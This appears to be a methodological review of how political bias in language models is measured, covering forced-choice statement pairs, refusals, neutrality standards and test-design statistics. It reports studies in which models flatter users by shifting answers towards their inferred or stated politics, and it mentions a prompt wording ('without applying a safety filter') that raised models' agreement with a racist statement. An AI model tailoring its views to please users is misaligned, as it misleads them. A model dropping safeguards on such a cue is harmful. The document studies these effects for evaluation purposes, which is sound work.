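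Both results describe the models that answered. Of the 72 models that he gave the Smartvote questions, Barmettler excluded the four heavy refusers, one that returned only eight answers and one duplicate. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped out of both analyses. How often a model refused in the referendum test depended on the language and on how much of the booklet it received:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
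| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% with the German summary, 54% in Romansh, 13% with the full text |
| Grok 4.20 | 50–73% in French and 22–27% in German with the two longer texts, under 9% otherwise |
| Mistral Large | 42% with the Romansh summary |

More context made Gemini refuse less and Grok refuse more. A tester who started with the full booklets would have kept Gemini in the sample but lost most of Grok's French answers. Language also changed how the models voted. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on 50%.

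### Who the model takes the user to be

Even when a model is given only a questionnaire, it may respond to the kind of person who would send one. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, varied only what the user revealed. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views.) They tested six models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Political Compass, Pew's typology and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, and collected 30,990 responses.

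For the survey questions, they calculated whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. The table gives the results for the 500 questions on which the two parties' supporters differed most.

| What the user revealed | Questions where the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

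Naming a conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points across the six models and put all of them closer to Republicans on most of the questions. Naming a progressive identity raised it by 10 to 17 points. The rise was smaller partly because a share that starts above 70% can increase by less than 30 points.

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the models had already assumed a left-leaning user. When they asked the models to describe who was probably asking a question, 94% of the 353 answers described a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked which answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. That rose to 87% for the progressive user and fell to 19% for the conservative one.

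If this is right, a tester who sends a bare questionnaire measures how the model answers pollsters and academics. Telling the models that the user was an academic auditor changed the results by at most 5 points, which could mean that they were already answering as they would for a similar user, or that the user's profession doesn't affect their answers. The models' reports about what the user wants to hear are also weak evidence of a cause, since a model may name the answer it was about to give. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports as evidence of how the models interpret the prompt, and don't claim that they reveal the computation behind the answer.

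The prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could interpret as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Some of the 28 to 62 points may therefore come from following an apparent instruction rather than from pleasing the user.

Real users rarely introduce themselves like that. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT could use only what it had retained from earlier conversations, and the effect was much smaller. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, so the team could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which were not told which answers used memory, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

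With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasise. Some pairs of answers differed far more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Both of the audit's outright recommendations came from runs with memory on.

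These figures are preliminary, and they measure how much memory changes the answers, not the answers' political position without it. They also can't be compared directly with the results from Törnberg and Schimmel, who used an explicit political label and multiple-choice questions on which the parties disagree most. The memory experiment used whatever ChatGPT had retained about each person and let it write freely. The Swedish study used no conversation history. Bruinsma says this differs from everyday use and that the team wants to examine the difference next.

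### When the forced choice reappears in advice

One experiment successfully used forced choices to predict the slant of advice, although the evidence so far suggests they are a poor guide. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions without a correct answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They wrote two opposing answers to each question and made each of six models choose between them six times at temperature 1, balancing the order of the answers. They counted the side a model picked more often as its position.

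The researchers then asked the models the same questions in three other forms, each time in a fresh conversation. In the first, the user asked for the strongest argument for one side. In the second, the user described the question as a hypothetical case and mentioned favouring one side. In the third, the user faced the decision personally, stated a preference and asked for advice. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the side the model had picked in the forced choice.

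Every question produced one score with the user on the model's side (s₁) and one with the user on the other side (s₂). From these the researchers calculated two quantities, with the same arithmetic that separates content from order in a statement pair:

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ 2

If the replies score +4 and −4, the model follows the user completely, and its own influence is 0. If they score +3 and +1, the model's own influence is 2 and the ask influence is 1, so the user's preference changes the strength of the reply but not its direction.

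When the user asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength (an average ask influence of 3.87), and their arguments reflected almost nothing of their forced choices. This agrees with the Swedish results for prompts that named a side. When the user wanted help with a decision, the models followed the user less, and their answers began to reflect their forced choices.

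On public policy, the models differed in how much their own views showed in their advice. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 and Ministral mostly supported whatever the user favoured. Grok 4.6 moved towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. In the forced choice, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. A tester who saw only the forced choices would have expected Muse to be opinionated, but it stated a view of its own in none of 282 policy replies.

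A forced choice can still predict subtler behaviour than a verdict, such as which side a reply criticises. Across all subjects in the hypothetical form, the replies one-sidedly criticised the user's preferred side 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side in the forced choice, and 16% of the time when it had picked the same side. If the models had only been testing the user's reasoning, the two figures should have been similar. The models presented the criticism as their own view in 15% of the critical replies. Claude did so in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%.

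Pradhan and colleagues also looked for the forced choice in the three open-weight models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to detect whether a request agreed with the side the model had picked. For Ministral on policy questions, the classifier was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost perfectly.

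They then pushed each model's activations away from the side it had chosen while it wrote a reply about a hypothetical case. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the side it had rejected. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. An equally strong push in a random direction didn't reverse the replies. When the user asked for an argument for one side, the original push made almost no difference. This is good evidence that, in at least two models, whatever determines the forced choice also affects the advice. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, but at half strength 96% were usable and the replies moved in the same direction.

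The experiment used only one English wording for each form and only users who stated a preference, and nobody has yet checked the judges against human ratings. The models also pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions, so a forced choice predicts ordinary use least well on political questions.

### Which difference accounts for what

The tests from 2026 differ in several ways at once:

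| Test | Access | Task | Topic | What the model had about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convovo, main test | API with web search | Name one candidate | US races | Nothing |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Users' own ChatGPT accounts | Answer a question | US politics | A stated priority in some questions, and memory on or off |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | API | Write a text | Swedish policy | Nothing |
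| Barmettler | API | Pick an answer or vote | Swiss policy | Nothing |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Direct calls to the models | Pick an answer | US survey questions | Nothing, or a stated identity |
| Pradhan and colleagues | API or local copy | Pick a side, argue or advise | Policy, morals and other subjects | Which side the user favoured |

Comparing two rows therefore seldom shows why their results differ. The 2 recommendations in 576 answers and the 97% for Democrats differ in product, wording and the user's history, and the second figure also leaves out refusals. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. When Convovo asked its question in the apps, changing only the product, the choices disappeared. Pradhan and colleagues kept the questions and models the same but changed the task, and found that the forced choice had almost no influence on requested arguments but a clear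 influence on advice. They also found a large difference between topics when the task stayed the same. The Princeton team tested personalisation by switching memory on and off in the same accounts, and found a small effect.

Forced choices may predict how models differ in ordinary use better than they predict the lean of any one model. Grok was to the right of the other models in the questionnaires that Sakhawat and colleagues used, picked Republicans in Convovo's test and wrote the most conservative texts on several Swedish issues. But these were different versions of Grok, and in the Swiss referendums it rejected both progressive and conservative bills. GPT's forced choices were less predictive, since its strong preference for Democratic candidates did not appear in the Swedish texts, which were mostly balanced.

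## Can paired choices show that a model is neutral?

Neutrality has no widely accepted definition, according to the Brookings study *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* At least five definitions are in use, and a test with statement pairs can measure only some of them. A model that names Democrats in almost every forced choice is partisan by one standard, but it is still neutral by another if it writes balanced texts about policy.

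### Five meanings of neutrality

A model can be neutral by taking no position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. A paired test can detect this behaviour through the answer rate if the prompt lets the model decline. If the prompt pushes for an answer, the test partly measures how well the model resists pressure. When a chatbot declined a quiz question, the Brookings researchers told it again to choose, up to five times, and most chatbots answered after one or two reminders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. It sometimes picked an option while explaining that the choice was arbitrary, and a script that records only the option would count that as a political preference.

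OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats it as bias when a model refuses a political question without a valid reason or presents political opinions as its own. By those rules, a model that has to choose between two political statements could count as biased whether it picks one or declines.

A different standard, implicit in political quizzes that put a zero between left and right, is that a neutral model chooses each side equally often. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) comes close to this view, claiming that if a model argues for both sides, nobody can reliably place it on an ideological scale, and it therefore isn't politically biased. A paired test measures this standard directly, as a lean of 50%, but very different models can have that lean.

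Another possible standard is public opinion, which a model meets if its answers are distributed like the population's. Many studies compare models with survey respondents. But Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, note that nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, suggest that developers could aim instead for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate before recommending a policy.

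A paired test can check whether a model's choices match public opinion if a sample of people answers the same pairs, but the result depends on the temperature. If 60% of people choose one statement and the model chooses it 60% of the time at temperature 1, the model would choose it every time at temperature 0. The tester also has to decide which public to compare the model with, because a model that matches Americans on health care would probably not match Swedes.

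Anthropic tests for *even-handedness*, which means treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A paired-choice test can't measure this because the model writes no analysis to compare. A model that mostly picks one side can still be even-handed. In the advice experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, the models argued for either side at nearly full strength, whichever side they had picked in the forced choice.

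Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue, and about the same amount from each. A bare "a" or "b" will rarely qualify, because it offers people on the other side nothing to approve of.

### Three models with the same average

Suppose a tester has ten statement pairs, each with one left-wing and one right-wing statement. The tester submits each pair 100 times to each of three models, with the left-wing statement first in half of the runs. The first model picks at random. The second always picks the left-wing statement on five of the pairs and the right-wing statement on the other five. The third always picks the statement that comes first.

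| Model | Average lean to the left | Lean on each pair | When the left statement is first | When it is second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Has fixed sides | 50% | 100% on five, 0% on five | 50% | 50% |
| Follows position | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The average is the same for all three models. Listing the lean for each pair identifies the model with fixed sides, and comparing the two orders identifies the one that chooses by position. A score near 50% can also come from a small model whose answers barely depend on the content, or from a model that never answers, if its refusals are scored as the midpoint.

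Models often take a fixed side on an issue. *MillStone* (2025) measured the stances of several models on debated issues and found that in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. A study of 31 models by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) describes them in its title as "often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent". A model's average can look moderate if it is extreme in opposite directions on different issues.

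The model that picks at random favours both sides equally over many users, but most people ask a question only once. Each of them gets either the left-wing or the right-wing statement, with no sign that another run could have gone the other way. Someone who asks about three different topics has a one-in-four chance of getting three answers from the same side. The 50% is an average over all the runs, so it can't show that any single answer was balanced. A model that gave every user the best arguments for both sides would treat each of them more neutrally, but a forced-choice test would count its replies as non-answers.

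### Why the zero point depends on the pairs

The tester's choice of statements determines which political position counts as the centre, a lean of 50%. Suppose policies on some issue lie on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a model at 5 always picks the statement closer to its own position.

| Left statement | Right statement | Dividing line | The model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Right |
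| 4 | 8 | 6 | Left |

A tester who wrote only pairs like the one in the top row would find that the model leans 100% to the right, while a tester who wrote only pairs like the one in the other row would find that it leans 100% to the left. An equal mix would give 50%, which would show only that half of the tester's dividing lines fall on each side of the model. The tester could move the dividing lines to the middle of public opinion, but then the standard of neutrality would be public opinion rather than equal choice.

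The choice of topics has a similar effect. In the Brookings study, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test by Rozado, yet Pew's typology quiz placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal". Stray and colleagues had Americans rate the answers of a later version, Grok 4.1. Its answers on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income got more approval from the liberal side, while those on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy got more from the conservative side. A tester could probably shift Grok's measured lean in either direction by adding pairs on one group of topics.

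Sometimes it isn't clear which statement is left-wing. Stray and colleagues found that views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide among the people they surveyed.

### Factual pairs and value pairs

A pair about whether Brexit has harmed the United Kingdom is partly factual, because economists can estimate its effects on trade and income. A pair about whether abortion should be legal is mainly about values, which no measurement could settle. Anomify gave the same instruction for both kinds, to pick the more accurate option, but a one-sided result can show that the model's answer matches the evidence only when the pair is factual.

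Mixing factual pairs with pairs about values can produce a lean even when a model has no preference about values. Suppose a test has 24 pairs, ten factual and 14 about values. The evidence supports the left-wing statement on eight of the factual pairs and the right-wing statement on two. A model that follows the evidence and splits evenly on values will pick the left-wing statement on the equivalent of 15 pairs (8 + 7), a lean of 62.5%. To reach 50% while still splitting evenly on values, it would have to pick the less accurate statement on three of the factual pairs. If the evidence mostly favoured the right, the same model would show a lean to the right.

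The boundary between the two kinds is also disputed. Even the Brexit pair involves values, since someone may think more national control is worth an economic loss and so deny that the country was harmed overall. Stray and colleagues suspect that most apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They don't conclude that a neutral model should avoid changing people's minds, because it would then have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

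Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, says some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh users' perceptions of slant. But in an interview in Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), he warns that "things we think are facts today may not be facts tomorrow and vice versa".

A similar disagreement arises about training. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and others, which found that training models to be truthful also made them lean further left. Phan and colleagues treat this as a bias that developers need to correct afterwards. Someone who thinks the evidence favours the left on the issues tested could read it as a gain in accuracy. Both readings predict the same choices, so a tester would have to check the factual pairs against outside evidence to tell which is right.

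### Comparing answers to opposing requests

Developers have mostly moved away from forced choices in their own evaluations. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and another to argue for the Republican approach. A grader model compares the two replies. The evaluation has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

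Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the main grader and one of the models tested, which is a reason to doubt its grades. GPT-5 agreed with its ratings of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar comparison agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But agreement between models doesn't prove that either is right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

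The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The requests were mostly about American politics, and each conversation ended after one reply.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still has a section on political even-handedness. Anthropic also measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it reports that the model acknowledges them much more often than Opus 4.7 does.

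OpenAI scores each reply separately instead. Its evaluation has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than the other
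- refusing without a valid reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 for bias and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. A test that uses only calmly worded statement pairs would miss the bias that appears on charged prompts.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses to requests for recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of the political responses could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

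The evaluation leaves out web search, which seems to have strongly affected Grok's choices of candidates in Convovo's test. Brookings also objects that OpenAI gives outsiders no way to reproduce the evaluation. OpenAI still relied on it a year later, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

Brookings makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's transparency, but Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers can use them. Phan and colleagues used them in May 2026. They also wrote their own test with 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. A model had to write both for and against each topic.

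They calculated two scores from these texts. For *Sentiment Consistency*, a judge model compares the tone and framing of the replies about the two topics. For *Helpfulness Consistency*, it rates how directly and fully each reply does what the user asked.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's prompts) | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
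| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after their training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 90% for even-handedness. A model can therefore help both sides about equally and still write about them quite differently. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when the user wanted criticism of Christianity, but when the subject was Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

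Grok's 53% is far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4 six months earlier. The newer version may be less even-handed, but the tests used different graders and possibly different settings, so the drop can't be attributed to the model alone.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a training method that rewards helpful replies with balanced framing. Phan and colleagues also made the trained model choose between American policy proposals, much as in a paired test. The model's even-handedness score had risen by 16 points, but its preferences, though more centrist, stayed in the same range. This is some evidence that forced choices and even-handedness scores measure different things.

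The Sentiment Consistency score is a valid measure of neutrality only if the two topics in a pair deserve the same tone. Obama and Reagan had different records, so some differences in tone may be accurate. The training also defines balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning text written by another model, so if those texts are lopsided, the trained model will be too.

The judge rates each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the Helpfulness Consistency score is the average of these ratings. Despite its name, the score doesn't compare the two sides. If the ratings count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both.

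### Asking people on both sides

Model graders may share the biases of the models they grade, so some researchers ask people instead. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. According to Harrison, Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven.

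Democrats' ratings make this result more convincing. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. That effect would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right, but they mostly saw the same slant as Republicans did.

However, people can perceive a slant in a correct answer and miss one in a false answer. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and Hall says that surveys of this size cost too much to repeat regularly. He adds that neutral answers may favour the status quo, which would itself be a slant. Stray and colleagues say that a refusal can have no slant and still be useless to everyone.

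Their own study measures approval instead of slant. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval from each of the two sides of an issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer lies on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The most neutral answer on the frontier is the one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

The researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ten for each of 20 divisive American issues. Five models answered them normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

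| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it lies on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |

Grok's default answers were almost perfectly even between the sides, but on 95% of the issues another answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other. A measure of equal treatment alone would have ranked Grok as the most neutral of the five models. GPT's default answers had the largest gap, because liberals liked them most.

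People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers from their own side's perspective, scoring them just under 0.7 compared with about 0.75. The gap was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where it was 26 points out of 100 for conservatives. A few people rejected balance outright, including one who wrote that school vouchers don't have two sides because the people who support them are wrong.

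The study shows that answers with broad approval exist, but a developer would still have to make a model produce them reliably. It also covers only the United States and, by design, only questions about values. Stray and colleagues expect that people on each side would object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push models towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Someone also has to decide which positions to include. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position if enough people hold it, regardless of its plausibility, so a "neutral" answer could include a popular falsehood.

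### What US federal rules ask for

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits US federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

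Federal agencies have since turned the order into contract rules. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a clause for AI contracts around October 1, 2026, before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The Pentagon sent its own guidance to acquisition leaders later in October (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

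The executive order doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score. It directs the officials who write the guidance to avoid being too prescriptive, and it lets companies disclose ideological judgments through documents such as system prompts and evaluations. A company could offer a paired-choice result as evidence, but the order's neutrality rule is about what developers intended. An uneven lean can come from the training text, the choice of pairs or the evidence on factual questions, without the developer intending it. A lean of 50% doesn't prove compliance either, since a developer could deliberately train a model to take opposite sides on different issues.

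The order's two requirements can also conflict. Brookings notes that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether and where these exist is partly a factual question. If a model picks the statement that systemic racism affects hiring, officials could disagree about whether the answer is truthful or ideological, and a paired test would give the same result either way.

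## How can the test be run so that its distortions are visible?

Anomify sent 2,400 requests to each model, running each of 24 statement pairs 100 times, all in one wording and apparently in one order. With the same number of requests, a tester can also measure how much wording, order and refusals affect the result. The design here gives each pair ten wordings, five with statement a first and five with b first, and runs each wording ten times at temperature 1.

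### Fewer runs, more wordings

For a fixed set of pairs, the variance of a model's average lean has one part from wording and one from random sampling:

variance of the average = σ²_wording ÷ (I × W) + σ²_run ÷ (I × W × R)

I is the number of pairs, W the number of wordings per pair and R the number of runs per wording. σ_wording is the *wording spread*, the standard deviation of the choice probability across wordings of the same pair. σ²_run is the variance of a single answer, which is p(1 − p) and can't exceed 0.25. The standard error is the square root of the total. (The earlier formula for a single prompt has only the part from runs.)

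Suppose the wording spread is 0.2, or 20 points, and the run variance is 0.25:

| Wordings per pair | Runs per wording | Variance from wording | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.00167 | 0.00010 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 50 | 0.00083 | 0.00010 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 20 | 0.00033 | 0.00010 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00017 | 0.00010 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00010 | 1.1 points |

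With one wording, 94% of the variance comes from the choice of wording, so even 1,000 runs per pair would reduce the standard error only from 4.2 to 4.1 points. Using ten wordings reduces it to 1.6 points without adding requests.

A hundred wordings would be better still, but someone would have to write 2,400 versions of the pairs. With one answer per wording, the tester also couldn't separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers tests scored by a language model, uses three runs because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

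Lowering the temperature cannot replace testing more wordings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, warns that a lower temperature makes repeated runs more consistent but does not reduce differences between prompts. At temperature 0, the wording spread can reach 0.5, which would give a test with one wording a standard error of 10 points.

In Kishore's simulated scores for English learners' writing, using four prompts once each gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.84, while using one prompt five times gave 0.78. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found a disadvantage to repetition in real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With the same number of requests, asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following a plan based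 on a small pilot study. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated part of their experiment three more times, which took 27,000 requests, and no model's result changed direction.

The evidence for adding wordings is more mixed. On MMLU, wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and Messing's plan added other wordings only after using all the questions. Political statements are probably more sensitive to wording than exam questions, but the 0.2 in the table is an assumption. A tester can check it by running a pilot on a few pairs, calculating the variance of the per-wording averages, and subtracting the part expected from random sampling (σ²_run ÷ R).

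### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the wordings as random draws from all the acceptable ways to ask the same question. Kishore recommends using six to ten versions and having two experts confirm, before data is collected, that the versions are equivalent. The check matters because a small change can turn a prompt into a different test. One of the introductions in *Navigating the digital spectrum* told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". That introduction raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale when models wrote an answer before choosing an option. Messing dropped an MMLU wording that didn't ask for a letter, because many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Keeping it and marking those replies wrong would have made wording appear to cause 70% of the variance.

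The formula also assumes that wording affects each pair independently. This assumption fails if all 24 pairs share one system prompt, as they did in Anomify's test. An instruction that pushes every pair 5 points to the left moves the average by 5 points, however many pairs there are. Messing's more general formula has a separate term for such shared effects, which shrinks only as the number of wordings increases. The tester should therefore vary the instruction along with the statements. If the effects of instructions typically differ by 5 points, the standard error is 6.5 points with one wording and 2.3 with ten.

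Half of the wordings put b first because the standard error doesn't include the effect of a fixed order. *Navigating the digital spectrum* also reverses the labels, which gives four arrangements. Ten wordings can't be divided equally among four arrangements, so a tester who wants to balance both order and labels would use eight or twelve.

Finally, the 1.6 points apply only to these 24 pairs. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes a score on a fixed set of questions from a score on the wider population they represent. In its data on 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. To make a claim about political issues in general, a tester has to add a third term:

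extra variance = σ²_pair ÷ I

If a model's lean differs between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 6.3 points with ten wordings and 7.4 with one. Most of the uncertainty then comes from having only 24 pairs, so the remedy is to write more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a correction for items drawn at random from a finite list. For example, if a tester draws 24 of a country's 48 recent referendums, the extra term is half as large. No formula covers 24 pairs that someone thought of, because they aren't a random sample of anything.

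### Two models on one pair

Here are invented results for two models, J and K, on a single pair. Each cell gives the number of a's, b's and non-answers in ten runs.

| Wording | Statement shown first | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 7, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |
| 2 | a | 9, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 4 |
| 3 | a | 4, 5, 1 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 4 | a | 8, 1, 1 | 6, 0, 4 |
| 5 | a | 5, 4, 1 | 6, 0, 4 |
| 6 | b | 3, 6, 1 | 2, 2, 6 |
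| 7 | b | 8, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 6 |
| 8 | b | 5, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 9 | b | 2, 7, 1 | 4, 0, 6 |
| 10 | b | 6, 3, 1 | 4, 0, 6 |

A report on this pair should contain the following table:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Picks a, picks b, non-answers | 57, 33, 10 | 38, 12, 50 |
| Answer rate | 90% | 50% |
| Picks a when a comes first | 33 of 45 (73%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Picks a when b comes first | 24 of 45 (53%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
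| Lean towards a, both orders weighted equally | 63% | 75% |
| Order effect | 10 points | 5 points |
| 95% interval for the lean | 45% to 81% | 55% to 95% |
| Worst-case bounds | 57% to 67% | 38% to 88% |
| Difference in lean, K minus J | | 12 points (−15 to 38) |
| Verdict | | Cannot be ranked |

Pooling all of K's answers instead of averaging the two orders would give 38 out of 50, or 76%. K answers more often when a comes first, so pooling would give that order more weight. The two methods differ by only 1 point here, but the gap grows with the order effect and with the difference in answer rates.

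The interval has to allow for wording. A Wilson interval for J's 57 out of 90 would run from 53% to 73%, but it treats answers to ten prompts as if they were answers to one. Instead, the tester calculates the share of a's for each wording and finds the standard deviation of the five shares in each order, s₁ and s₂:

standard error = ½ × √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5)

For J, the standard deviations are 0.230 and 0.265, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points. With so few wordings, the correct multiplier is 2.31 (from the t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96, so the margin is 18 points. This calculation is simple because the invented models give the same number of usable answers for every wording within an order. Real models won't, so the tester can instead resample whole wordings at random thousands of times and measure how much the lean varies. Kashif and colleagues did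 this with their prompts, keeping all the replies to each prompt together.

The table gives the worst-case bounds next to the lean so readers can see how much it depends on the non-answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) similarly reports results for complete cases alongside results with missing values repaired, and doesn't replace refusals with forced choices.

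To compare the models, the tester subtracts J's share from K's for each wording and applies the same formula to the ten differences. The resulting interval includes zero, so K's higher lean could be due to chance. The bounds are also inconclusive, because K's range contains all of J's. The counts don't establish that J favours a, since its interval includes 50%. K does favour a when it answers, but its non-answers could reverse that. The clearest difference is that K declines more often than J in every wording.

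With data from all 24 pairs, the margin of error for the difference between the models' averages would be about 5 points, so an average gap of 12 points would be clear. But if K still declined to answer in half of its runs, its bounds would still be 50 points apart, and the tester could rank the models only on the answers they gave.

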